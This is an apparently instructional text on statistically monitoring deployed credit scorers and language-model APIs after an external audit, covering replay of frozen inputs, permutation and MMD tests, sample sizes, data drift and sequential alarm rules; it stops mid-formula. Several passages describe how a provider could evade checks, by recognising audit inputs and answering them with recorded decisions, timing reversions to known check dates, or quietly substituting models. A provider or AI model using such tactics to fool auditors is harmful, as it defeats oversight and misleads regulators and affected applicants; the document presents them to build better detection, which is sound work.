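# Periodic monitoring of a deployed predictor to detect changes made after an external audit

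## What an audit certifies and how the audited predictor can change

A predictor is any system that maps an input to an output, such as a credit scorer that approves or refuses loan applications or a language model that answers questions. The provider runs the predictor and can change it at any time. An external audit is a test of the predictor by an outside party, the auditor. In the simplest kind of audit, the auditor sends inputs, collects the outputs, computes a quantity from them and compares it with a limit. Periodic monitoring means repeating such a test after the audit to find out whether the predictor now in use is still the audited version.

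Audits can cover much more than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls for auditors of the leading AI companies to also examine governance, information security and internal use of models. Monitoring concerns the predictor's behaviour, which is among the fastest-changing things an audit can cover.

### What the auditor measures, and why it carries a date

Take lending. A common measure of fairness is statistical parity, the difference between the approval rates of two groups. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, write it for a model f and a population of cases D as

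gap(f, D) = | P(f(x) = 1, given x in group A) − P(f(x) = 1, given x in group B) |

where f(x) = 1 means approval. The D matters. An approval gap belongs to a model together with the people who apply, so the number can move when either one does.

A deployed model can change before an audit of it is finished. In December 2020 the online lender Upstart and two advocacy groups agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as independent monitor of Upstart's lending model. The firm divided the approval rate of each protected group by that of a control group, and treated a ratio below 0.90 as large enough to matter if chance was an unlikely explanation. The ratio for Black applicants was below that threshold. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports that the firm then looked for an alternative model with a smaller disparity and found one that would probably have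 been a viable replacement. By then Upstart had updated its model, in what may have been a routine change, so Relman Colfax could only recommend that Upstart apply the same method to its current model.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, calls an audit result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object" and defines its temporal validity as the period during which it still accurately describes what the audited name returns. The result doesn't show how long that period is. Facchini's evidence comes from an audit of language models repeated over 13 months. Brundage and colleagues think a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety configuration, and expire when any of them no longer holds. Rules that accept one audit a year, such as New York City's for hiring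 tools, in effect treat results as valid for much longer.

### How the result stops being true

The simplest way for a provider to change an audited predictor is to retrain it or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. Providers have ordinary reasons to do this. Ajarra and Basu describe a business whose simple linear model starts to miss patterns as its customer data grow, and another whose model fits calm markets but fails in volatile ones. Developers of language models also retrain them to block newly discovered ways around their safeguards.

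In a swap, the provider puts another model, usually a cheaper one, behind the same name. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes substitution on every request from dilution, where the other model answers only a fraction of requests. Small fractions are a problem for monitoring because, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out, they save the provider money while leaving most responses unchanged. If a substitute handles 5% of requests and gives a different answer from the original on one in five of those, 1% of all answers change.

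The provider can also keep the model but serve it differently. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) includes among such changes quantization (compressing the model by storing its parameters at lower precision), edits to the system prompt (hidden instructions that precede the user's text), different graphics processors or compilers, and routing errors that send requests to misconfigured servers. Changes to output filters also belong in this category. Any of these changes can be accidental. The same paper describes infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded the answers of its Claude models for weeks before anyone identified them. At the peak, 16% of requests to one model were affected.

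A monitor has to test the endpoint (one address at which one provider serves one named model) that the affected people depend on, with the settings they get. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to be brief, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. All three problems were in the product, and Anthropic found that its programming interface was unaffected. An auditor who sent test questions to that interface would have had no reason to raise an alarm, even though the product's users were getting worse service.

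From here on, drift means a change in the predictor's behaviour under an unchanged name, caused by updates or by changes in serving. Facchini makes a slightly different distinction, between "version drift", where the same model is delivered in a new way, and "product drift", where the provider replaces or withdraws the model. Heavy retraining could count as either drift or a swap, but which one hardly matters for detection.

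Data drift is different because the predictor stays the same while the applicants change. Suppose a lender approves 60% of salaried applicants in group B and 34% of self-employed ones, and equal numbers of each apply. The group's approval rate is 47%. If 70% of its applicants are self-employed next year, the rate falls to 41.8%, although the lender would treat each applicant as before. A regulator may well care about that fall, but the provider has changed nothing, and resending old inputs cannot reveal it because they hold the population fixed. Finding data drift requires fresh cases from the live population, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, lists it among the barriers that practitioners struggle with. The monitoring discussed here is meant to catch changes to the predictor itself,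 whether through drift or swaps.

### Why honest and deliberate changes look alike

An outside auditor sees only that the outputs differ and cannot tell from them what the provider intended. The size of the difference doesn't settle the question, because the best evidence suggests that honest maintenance can change the outputs more than cheating does.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, ran an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, as a coding agent in nine configurations that an honest provider might use, and compared these with copies that had altered weights. They measured how far each agent's behaviour lay from that of the default configuration, in standardized units. Three of the honest configurations had median distances between 4.6 and 13.5, while three altered copies (one compressed to 4 bits, one lightly edited, one with its tendency to refuse removed) lay between 1.7 and 3.1. A tolerance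 wide enough to clear every honest configuration therefore missed all three altered copies. When the auditor compared honest services with the default alone, false accusations on the open models rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit grew from one batch of tasks to four. One should expect this rise, because honest configurations do differ from the default and a larger sample detects the difference more reliably.

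Lu and colleagues propose listing in advance which configurations the provider may use, and accusing it only if none of them explains the evidence. *API-TAIL* defines honesty in the same way. The distinction between an authorized configuration and a substitution is then partly a matter of agreement. In the Qwen experiment, compression to 8 bits counted as authorized and compression to 4 bits as substitution, a choice that could not have been derived from the outputs. The problem is probably milder for a credit scorer, which has no reasoning mode or hidden prompt to adjust.

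*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tests for any systematic difference, whatever its cause, because any such difference could disrupt research or applications built on the model. An alarm from such a test is a reason to question the provider and perhaps repeat the audit, but it does not show that the provider acted in bad faith.

### Two kinds of test, and how they fail

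An identity test checks whether the predictor still gives the same outputs as the audited version. If a credit scorer always gives the same application the same decision, the auditor can store a set of applications (frozen inputs) with the decisions recorded at the audit, and resubmit the applications later. A single mismatch then proves a change. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and their internal probabilities also vary between identical requests, depending on which machine handles them and what other requests it is processing. An identity test for a language model therefore has to compare distributions of outputs statistically.

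A property test checks whether the audited quantity is still within its limit. It can disagree sharply with an identity test. If a lender with approval rates of 50% and 47% for two groups replaced its model with coin tosses weighted to those rates, about half of all decisions would change, but the gap would stay at 3 points and the lender would pass a property test. An identity test, meanwhile, would flag even an update that improves the model and harms nobody. Ajarra and Basu consider a ban on meaningful updates too restrictive, so they build their theory around updates that change the model, even to a different type, but keep the audited property.

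Each test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports a change when there was none. Its power is the probability that it reports a change of a given size when there was one. Some papers instead give the miss probability, which is one minus the power. A power figure means little without the size of the change, since a test that always detects a full swap may almost never detect a dilution of 1%. The acceptable false-alarm rate is a choice, and *API-TAIL* requires a rate of at most 0.10 for every honest endpoint in its evaluation. This result must hold in at least 16 of 20 repetitions with new calibration data.

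Repeated checks also have a detection delay, the time between a change and the alarm it causes. A monthly check with perfect power can still leave a change undetected for up to a month.

### What the auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access can see only a predictor's inputs and outputs. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), this is the typical position of an external regulator. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is also the least access an auditor should accept, because it yields evidence about the specific system under audit and because a machine, unlike a hiring manager, can be asked the same question any number of times. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice, but in monitoring this holds only if the provider gives the auditor the same predictor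 as everyone else.

Some language model services return log probabilities along with the answer. A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a log probability is the logarithm of the probability it gives to a possible next token. These numbers can reveal a change in the model even when the visible answer stays the same. The numerical score behind a credit decision would help in the same way, since it can fall from 612 to 609 without turning an approval into a refusal. However, in a 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues found log probabilities at only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred language models.

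An auditor with access to the parameters, often called white-box access, can compare the model with a stored copy, but must still establish that this is the model answering the public. "Grey-box" access falls between black-box and white-box access, and authors disagree about what it includes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) includes sampling probabilities, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses the term for server logs, system prompts and records of tool use. It is safer to state what the auditor can access than to rely on the term.

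### A lender with 10,000 frozen inputs

In an invented example, a lender's predictor approves 50% of group A and 47% of group B, and the limit on the gap is 5 points. (Relman Colfax's threshold would give the same limit here, since 45 divided by 50 is 0.90.) The auditor holds 10,000 frozen inputs, half from each group, with their recorded decisions, including 2,500 approvals in group A and 2,350 in group B. After the audit, an unannounced update flips 1% of the decisions, or 100 of the 10,000. The effect on the gap depends on which decisions flip.

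| Where the 100 flips fall | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in each direction in each group | 50% | 47% | 3 points |
| 100 refusals in B become approvals | 50% | 49% | 1 point |
| 100 approvals in B become refusals | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| 50 refusals in A become approvals, 50 approvals in B become refusals | 51% | 46% | 5 points |

With groups of equal size, 100 flips can move the gap by at most 2 points, so in the worst case the gap reaches the limit but does not exceed it. A second update of the same kind could raise it to 7 points. If only 2,000 of the inputs came from group B, a single update that removed 100 of that group's approvals would lower its approval rate by 5 points and widen the gap to 8.

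If the auditor compared new decisions with recorded ones, it would find 100 mismatches in every row of the table, including the two rows where nobody has grounds for complaint. Measuring the gap instead would avoid flagging those two rows, but the auditor would then miss that the lender has begun to change its model without notice.

A monitor has to decide when to check the predictor. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question. Brundage and colleagues would match the frequency to the speed of change, with yearly or half-yearly reviews of governance and continuous automated checks of API behaviour. Predictability also matters, because a provider that knows the schedule can restore the audited version on the day of a check.

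The auditor also has to decide what to assume about the lender. If the lender is merely careless, the auditor can reuse the same 10,000 inputs for years. If the lender wants to pass the check, it can log the audit, return the recorded decisions whenever those 10,000 applications reappear, and use a new model for everyone else. The comparison would then show no mismatches. New applications would avoid this problem, but the auditor has no recorded decisions for them. Under black-box access, the lender has already seen every input for which the auditor has a recorded decision.

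## Statistical tests for a single check

A year after the audit, the auditor returns to the lender and checks once whether the predictor now in use differs from the audited version. The calculations below assume that the lender answers the auditor with the same predictor it uses for everyone else.

### Replaying frozen inputs

With a deterministic predictor, one whose decisions involve no chance, the auditor resends the frozen inputs and looks for mismatches. Let d be the share of applications whose decision has changed. A randomly drawn application has kept its old decision with probability 1 − d, and n such applications have all kept theirs with probability (1 − d)^n, so

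probability of at least one mismatch = 1 − (1 − d)^n

If a change alters 1% of decisions, testing 299 applications gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the fraction of decisions changed, so a change in 5% of decisions takes 59 applications and a change in 0.1% takes 2,995.

By the same formula, if all 10,000 frozen inputs get the same decisions as before, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of decisions have changed, but cannot conclude that none have. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) points out that agreement on a sample never establishes that two models are the same function. To establish that, the auditor needs records of the model itself.

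A change confined to a small group is easy to miss. Suppose an update flips 10% of the decisions for self-employed applicants in group B, who make up 2% of applicants on file. Overall d is then only 0.2%, and a random sample of 299 applications would have a 45% chance of detecting the change. If the auditor sampled only from that subgroup, 29 applications would give a 95% chance. Inputs on which the predictor is nearly undecided are even more sensitive to changes, and Chauvin and colleagues search for such inputs to test language models cheaply. However, mismatches among hand-picked inputs do not give an estimate of overall d.

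### What a mismatch proves

A mismatch proves a change only if the outputs are deterministic, which depends on the hardware and numerical settings as well as the model. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) varied the hardware and numerical settings while keeping the trained models, records and decision thresholds fixed. Their records included 69,370 mortgage applications from California. Running the same configuration twice gave the same decisions. But switching to TF32, a number format that rounds values before multiplying them, flipped 23 of the mortgage decisions made by a small language model, and serving the same model in an 8-bit format flipped 1,789.

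By the formula above, replaying 299 of those applications would almost certainly reveal the 8-bit format but would reveal TF32 only 9% of the time. Replaying 10,000 would reveal TF32 96% of the time. An auditor with a large file of frozen inputs should therefore expect an occasional mismatch from a provider who has changed only a numerical setting. That counts as drift, though hardly the kind an audit is meant to guard against. The problem is smaller for logistic regression and decision trees, the models lenders traditionally use, because their decisions never changed when only the arithmetic did.

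Recorded scores help explain a mismatch, because every decision that flipped under TF32 had a score close to the threshold. A mismatch on an application far from the threshold therefore needs another explanation. Zhang and Chu propose that any change of hardware, driver or precision should reopen the audit, and that the audit should stand only if rescoring its records reproduces the decisions and verdicts.

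The auditor can measure how much the outputs vary on their own by repeating requests at the time of the audit, although two matching runs do not prove that the outputs are stable. One of Zhang and Chu's configurations gave the same decisions on two runs and then changed four on a third. If repeated requests differ 0.1% of the time, the auditor should expect 10 mismatches among 10,000 replayed inputs. Setting the alarm at 16 or more mismatches keeps the false-alarm rate just under 5%. A real change in 1% of decisions would add about 100 mismatches, so it would still be obvious.

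Language models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where they always choose the most probable token. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Because the processor rounds after each addition, the order affects the result. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) identifies this dependence on the batch as a frequent cause of varying answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of answers from OpenAI's interface, requested with fixed random seeds, diverged at a small number of token positions.

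### A permutation test by hand

For a predictor with random outputs, let P be the distribution of the audited version's outputs and Q the distribution of the current version's. The null hypothesis is that P = Q. The auditor uses a sample from each to compute a test statistic, which grows with the difference between the samples, and raises an alarm if the statistic is larger than chance would plausibly produce under the null hypothesis. A permutation test uses the samples themselves to determine how large a statistic chance would produce.

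Suppose the lender uses a language model to score applications from 1 to 10. At the audit, the auditor sent one application five times and received scores of 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9. Today the same application gets 3, 4, 5, 5 and 7.

1. The auditor computes the test statistic, here the absolute difference between the two averages: 7.6 − 4.8 = 2.8.
2. The auditor pools the ten scores and ignores which of them came from the audit.
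3. The auditor splits the pool into two sets of five in every possible way. There are 252 ways.
4. For each split, the auditor computes the difference again. One split, for example, has 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 on one side and 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6 on the other, a difference of 3.2.
5. The auditor counts the splits with a difference of at least 2.8. There are 6, so the p-value is 6/252, or 2.4%. This is below 5%, and the auditor raises an alarm.

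If the model has not changed, the labels "then" and "now" are arbitrary, and each of the 252 splits was equally likely to be the one observed. This property is called exchangeability. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) explains that when it holds, a permutation test keeps to its false-alarm rate at any sample size. That rate is for one check, and repeating the check every month raises the chance of at least one false alarm. Small samples do limit the test's power. With three scores on each side there are only 20 splits, so the p-value cannot fall below 10% and the test can never raise an alarm at the 5% level.

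With fifty scores on each side there are about 10^29 splits, so the auditor draws some at random. If b of B random splits have a statistic at least as large as the observed one, then

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

where the added ones count the observed split itself. With 999 random splits, of which 12 are at least as extreme, p is 1.3%. The formula is a general one, and *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022) uses it to compare samples of genes.

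*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies such tests to language models behind a commercial interface, where P can come from the same interface at an earlier date. An auditor who has a copy of the audited model can instead draw fresh samples from it repeatedly to see how much the results vary by chance. The permutation test needs only the recorded answers but may have less power.

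If the auditor sent a fixed set of inputs, answers are exchangeable only with other answers to the same input. Even then, server load alone could make the two samples differ if all the audit's requests went out on one quiet night and all of today's went out in a busy hour. Spreading both sets of requests over several days makes this less likely.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Averages work for scores but not for text. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, develop a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs only a way to measure how similar two outputs are. A function that does this is called a kernel, k(a, b). If x and x′ are independent answers from the audited version, and y and y′ are independent answers from the current one, then

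MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

where E is the average over random draws. The first two terms are the average similarity between answers from the same version, and the last is twice the average similarity across versions. If nothing has changed, answers resemble each other as much across versions as within them, and the result is zero. The auditor estimates each term from the pairs in the samples, leaving out the comparison of an answer with itself, and then applies the permutation test.

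The choice of kernel determines which changes the test can find. Suppose the kernel for the same ten scores is 1 when two scores are equal and 0 otherwise. Of the 20 ordered pairs of audit scores, 2 match, so the average is 0.1. The average for today's scores is also 0.1. Of the 25 pairs that combine an audit score with one of today's, 1 matches, so the average is 0.04. The estimate of MMD² is 0.1 + 0.1 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.12, and 108 of the 252 splits give a value at least as large. The p-value is therefore 43%, whereas the same data gave 2.4% before. The p-value is higher because this kernel treats 3 and 8 as no more different than 7 and 8, so it ignores the size of the scores, which is what changed.

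The kernel k(a, b) = a × b has the opposite weakness. It reduces MMD² to the squared difference of the averages, so it cannot distinguish a model that gives 5 and 6 equally often from one that gives 1 and 10 equally often. Gretton and colleagues say the kernel should be rich enough that MMD is zero only when P = Q, but restrictive enough that the estimate converges quickly as the sample grows.

For long texts, the exact-match kernel is nearly useless in small samples because often no two answers are identical. Gao and colleagues favour a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and in their simulations it detected most kinds of change with the fewest samples. However, it can't detect a change that leaves each token equally common at each position. For example, if the audited version answers "yes, probably" half the time and "no, certainly" the other half,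 and its replacement answers "yes, certainly" and "no, probably" equally often, the two versions never give the same answer, but the MMD with this kernel is exactly zero.

At the other extreme, the auditor can use a kernel that depends only on whether each answer is correct. The test then detects only changes in accuracy, which makes it a property test.

### How many applicants a property test needs

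For the lender, the audited property is the approval gap. Suppose the auditor draws n recent applicants from each group and wants to notice if the gap has risen from 3 points to 8, because group B's approval rate has fallen from 47% to 42%. A single decision, counted as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, has variance p(1 − p), where p is the approval rate. The estimated gap therefore has the standard error

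SE = √[ (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / n ]

For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the auditor raises an alarm when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from 3 points. For 80% power, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line. The 5-point rise must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.42 × 0.58) / 0.05² ≈ 1,550 per group

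*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formula. With 1,550 applicants per group, the standard error is 1.8 points and the upper alarm line is at 6.5 points. An auditor who cares only about increases can replace the critical value of 1.96 with 1.64 and needs only about 1,220 applicants per group. The smaller group determines how long the check takes. If 300 people from group B apply each month, collecting 1,550 takes over five months.

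This calculation tests whether the gap has risen. Testing whether it exceeds the 5-point limit takes more applicants, because a gap of 8 points is only 3 above the limit. With the same error rates, the auditor needs about 4,300 applicants per group. Showing that the lender complies takes even more. A test may fail to find a violation because it had too few applicants, so auditors who want positive evidence of compliance have to reverse the hypotheses, as Singh and colleagues note, and presume a violation unless they can reject that hypothesis. If the true gap is still 3 points, this requires about 9,800 applicants per group.

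The figure of 1,550 also depends on the original 3 points being exact, but the audit only estimated them, so the variance of its estimate must be added to that of the new one. If the audit drew 5,000 applicants from each group, the new check needs about 2,260 per group instead of 1,550. If both samples are the same size, each needs about 3,120 per group. If the audit drew fewer than about 1,570 per group, its estimate is too uncertain for any later sample to detect the rise with 80% power. Auditors who plan to monitor should therefore make the first sample larger than the audit alone requires. A test against the fixed limit of 5 points avoids the problem because it doesn't use the old estimate.

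Testing error rates usually takes more data than testing approval rates. In an example that Singh and colleagues compute from US census data, 855 people are enough to detect a 9-point gap in how often a model predicts a high income. Detecting an 11-point gap in how often it correctly identifies high earners takes more people, 1,379, because only actual high earners count towards that rate. To measure a lender's error rates, the auditor also has to wait until borrowers repay or default.

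Estimates of the absolute gap are also biased when the true gap is near zero. If two groups have equal approval rates, chance will still make the estimated rates differ, and taking the absolute value turns every such difference into a positive gap. Ceross and Zhu work through a case where the old model has no gap, the new one has a gap of 5 points, and each period's sample has 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other. The estimated increase is only 3.05 points on average, because chance inflates the old model's gap by about 2 points and the new model's hardly at all. Averaging over ten periods reduces the variance of the estimate but not its bias. Testing the signed difference, which keeps track of which group is ahead, avoids this bias.

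### Why the cheaper test cannot settle whether a change matters

Replaying 299 frozen inputs reveals a change in 1% of decisions, while the property test needs 3,100 applicants to detect a 5-point rise in the approval gap. Replay needs fewer inputs because an unchanged deterministic predictor produces no mismatches, whereas the approval gap varies from one sample of applicants to the next even if the lender has changed nothing.

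When outputs are randomized, testing for exact equality also takes fewer samples than testing for approximate equality. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) shows how the number of samples depends on m, the number of possible outputs. To distinguish two identical distributions from two that are at least some fixed distance apart, the auditor needs on the order of m^(2/3) samples from each. If the auditor wants to let differences of up to half that distance pass, the number grows to the order of m/log m. For a million possible outputs, this is roughly 10,000 against 72,000, ignoring constant factors. The test for exact equality has no guarantee for small differences, so it may raise an alarm over a change too small to matter.

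A larger MMD doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. On a set of programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found that the MMD between two services correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.39).

Zhang and Chu's experiments show how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ. The 8-bit format changed 2.6% of the small model's mortgage decisions, which replay would catch easily. But no model's verdict changed in any configuration under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that flags a group selected at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. Verdicts sometimes changed under a stricter tolerance of 5 points. In one case, a larger language model that classified people as employed or not failed with a gap of 5.7 points between men and women. Its 8-bit version passed with a gap of 4.2 points, but it also selected 54% of people instead of 45%.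 When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit version also failed, with a gap of 5.4 points. Its earlier pass is therefore weak evidence that it treated men and women more equally.

Frozen inputs can also reduce the number of samples the property test needs. If the old and new decisions concern the same applicants, those whose decisions stayed the same drop out of the comparison, and only the flips contribute noise. If the rise from 3 to 8 points comes entirely from approvals in group B that became refusals, about 150 frozen inputs per group are enough, compared with 1,550 fresh applicants. An update that also flips decisions in both directions would require more. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) used constant data this way to measure how the errors of commercial prediction services changed over time. Choosing the inputs adaptively required up to 90% fewer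 samples than choosing them at random.

### Separating model change from data drift

Frozen inputs, however, describe the people who applied at the time of the audit. Data drift alone can push the gap among current applicants over its limit. In the earlier example, a larger share of self-employed applicants cut group B's approval rate from 47% to 41.8%. If group A stays at 50%, the gap grows from 3 to 8.2 points.

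*Retiring Adult* (2021) tested fixed income-prediction models on US census data and found that their accuracy and their gaps between racial groups varied unpredictably from state to state but were much more stable from year to year. A lender's expansion into a new region is therefore a stronger reason to run a new property test than another year of operation. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) argues that an auditor who applies the test's limit to a different population needs a new justification for it.

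The auditor can separate the two causes by combining replay with live traffic. Suppose that, in addition to the shift towards self-employment, an update lowers the approval rate of self-employed applicants in group B from 34% to 30%. There are four possible combinations of model and population:

| Approval gap | Applicants at the audit | Applicants now |
|---|---|---|
| Audited version | 3 points (recorded at the audit) | 8.2 points (needs a stored copy of the model) |
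| Current predictor | 5 points (replay of frozen inputs) | 11 points (live traffic) |

An auditor with black-box access can measure every cell except the one that needs a stored copy. The gap has risen by 8 points. The update accounts for 2 of them, since the gap among the original applicants rose from 3 to 5 on replay. The other 6 come from the change in who applies. If the gap had widened in live traffic but replay had produced no mismatches, data drift would be the natural explanation.

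With a stored copy of the audited version, the auditor could run it on today's applicants and get a slightly different split, with 5.2 points from data drift and 2.8 from the update. The update's effect is larger in this split because the update hurts self-employed applicants, who are now more numerous. Both splits are correct, but a provider will prefer the one that attributes less to the update, so the auditor should choose the method before seeing the results. The stored copy is better for judging how the update affects current applicants.

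Ceross and Zhu use such a copy, giving the same fresh cases to the updated model and the original one in each period. The original model's rates can change only if the population changes, so the difference between the two models isolates the effect of updating. They recommend reporting each group's rates alongside the gap between groups, because the gap can also narrow when the better-off group starts to do worse. Even with this design, the conclusions can be sensitive to how uncertainty intervals are computed. In 2,000 simulated audits of one setting, switching from one standard method to another raised the number of correct firm conclusions from 78 to 376 and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43.

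An audited error rate can also rise without any change to the model, because the same kinds of people apply but default more often, for instance in a recession. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates this effect from a change in the mix of applicants by comparing the old and new error rates on the kinds of cases that occur in both periods. To do the same, the auditor needs the outcomes of recent loans, which neither replay nor the lender's decisions on live applications can supply.

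## Alarm rules for a long series of checks

A yearly check can leave a changed predictor in use for months, so an auditor will usually want to check more often. Repeated checks of a deterministic credit scorer cause no false alarms, because replaying frozen inputs to an unchanged predictor never produces a mismatch. But tests on random outputs or fresh applicants can raise false alarms, and each repetition adds another chance of one.

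### How false alarms accumulate

If the auditor runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week, each time on fresh data, an unchanged predictor passes all 52 checks in a year with probability 0.95^52, or about 7%. The auditor therefore raises at least one false alarm in about 93% of years in which nothing changed, and an average of 2.6 false alarms in each such year. A provider that is falsely accused two or three times a year can easily justify ignoring later alarms.

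If each week's test uses all the data collected so far, false alarms accumulate more slowly, because successive results are similar, but they still accumulate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A standard test with a 10% false-alarm rate kept to that rate when they applied it once, but soon exceeded it when they recomputed the result as the data came in.

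### Dividing the error rate among the checks

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the year at or below 5%, the auditor runs each of the 52 checks with a false-alarm chance of 5%/52, or about 0.1%. The chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the chances for each check, so the correction works even if the results are related.

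The correction reduces the power of each check. For example, the property test needs 1,550 applicants per group to detect a rise in the approval gap from 3 points to 8 with 80% power. At the corrected rate, an alarm requires an estimate 3.30 standard errors from 3 points instead of 1.96, and the power of each check falls to 31%. Restoring it to 80% takes about 3,400 applicants per group at every check.

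An auditor who doesn't know how long monitoring will last can divide the 5% into ever smaller parts, one for each check. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare halving the allowance at each check with shrinking it in proportion to 1/i² at the i-th check. At the tenth check, the first rule allows 0.005% and the second 0.03%. In their simulation, halving reduced the allowance so quickly that the margin of error did not shrink as data accumulated. Both rules were also less sensitive than the betting method explained below.

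### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, does not fix the number of observations in advance. Suppose the lender approved 50% of group A and 47% of group B at the audit, and the auditor wants to notice a rise to 55% for group A. If group B's rate stayed the same, that rise would widen the gap from 3 points to 8.

1. The auditor starts with the number 1.
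2. After each new decision about someone in group A, the auditor multiplies the number by the probability of that decision at a 55% approval rate, divided by its probability at 50%. An approval multiplies it by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and a refusal by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9.
3. The auditor raises an alarm when the number reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm. For α = 1%, the threshold is 100.

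If the approval rate is still 50%, the multiplier is 1 on average, so the number behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game that starts with $1. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%, because if it were higher, a plan to quit at $100 would return more than the $1 stake on average. This bound, called Ville's inequality, holds for the entire series, so the auditor may check the number after every decision. Wald's original test also has a lower threshold, at which the auditor stops and accepts that nothing has changed, but an auditor who has to keep monitoring omits it.

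The 1% guarantee depends on the true rate at the time of the audit being exactly 50%. If the true rate was 51% but the audit sample showed 50%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is about 6%.

### The fewest observations an alarm can take

No test with the same guarantee can be much faster. Let P be the distribution of the audited version's outputs and Q that of the current version. Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, give a known lower bound for any test that raises a false alarm with probability at most α and is certain to detect Q eventually:

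average number of observations before an alarm ≥ log(1/α) / KL(Q, P)

Here log is the natural logarithm and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(Q, P) = Σ Q(y) log( Q(y) / P(y) )

summed over all possible outputs y. It measures how much evidence against P an average output from Q supplies. In the example, it is also the average growth per decision in the logarithm of Wald's number after the change:

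KL = 0.55 × log(1.1) + 0.45 × log(0.9) ≈ 0.00501

Since log(100) is 4.605, the bound is 4.605/0.00501, or about 920 decisions. Wald's test needs between 920 and 939 decisions on average. The small excess arises because the number can jump past 100. Individual delays have a standard deviation of roughly 600 decisions. A single one-sided test at the 1% level, with its sample size fixed in advance, would need about 1,000 decisions for 80% power.

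Small changes take many decisions to detect. Detecting a rise to 52.5% takes about 3,680 decisions, four times as many as detecting a rise to 55%. A stricter false-alarm rate adds far fewer, since lowering α from 1% to 0.1% raises the bound only from 920 to 1,380.

The auditor of a language model rarely knows what an altered version would look like. Harris and colleagues have the auditor guess from the provider's incentive. A provider that charges by the token earns more from longer answers, so their auditor trained its own copy of the audited model to write longer answers and used that copy as the alternative in Wald's test. For each answer, the auditor computes the probability under both models and multiplies the running product by their ratio. The auditor needs the parameters of the audited model, but not those of the model in use.

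One experiment used the test with α = 5% on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. The provider's version was trained separately for the same incentive. The auditor needed 4.4 to 6.6 answers on average, depending on the training target, compared with 1.8 to 2.5 for an auditor who knew the altered model exactly. False-alarm rates were between 1% and 6% in 100 trials. The auditor needed few answers because a passage of text contains far more evidence than one credit decision, and because the training had changed the model substantially.

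### CUSUM, for a change that starts midway

Wald's test works best if the change has already happened when monitoring starts. While the approval rate stays at 50%, the number tends to shrink, because one approval and one refusal together multiply it by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. If the lender decides 100 group A applications a week and changes its model after a year, the number will typically have fallen to a few trillionths by then. Reaching 100 from there takes about 6,100 more decisions on average, or 61 weeks, compared with nine weeks if the model had changed before monitoring started.

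The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by never carrying forward a number below 1. If L_n is the multiplier for the n-th decision, the recursion is

M_n = L_n × max(M_(n−1), 1)

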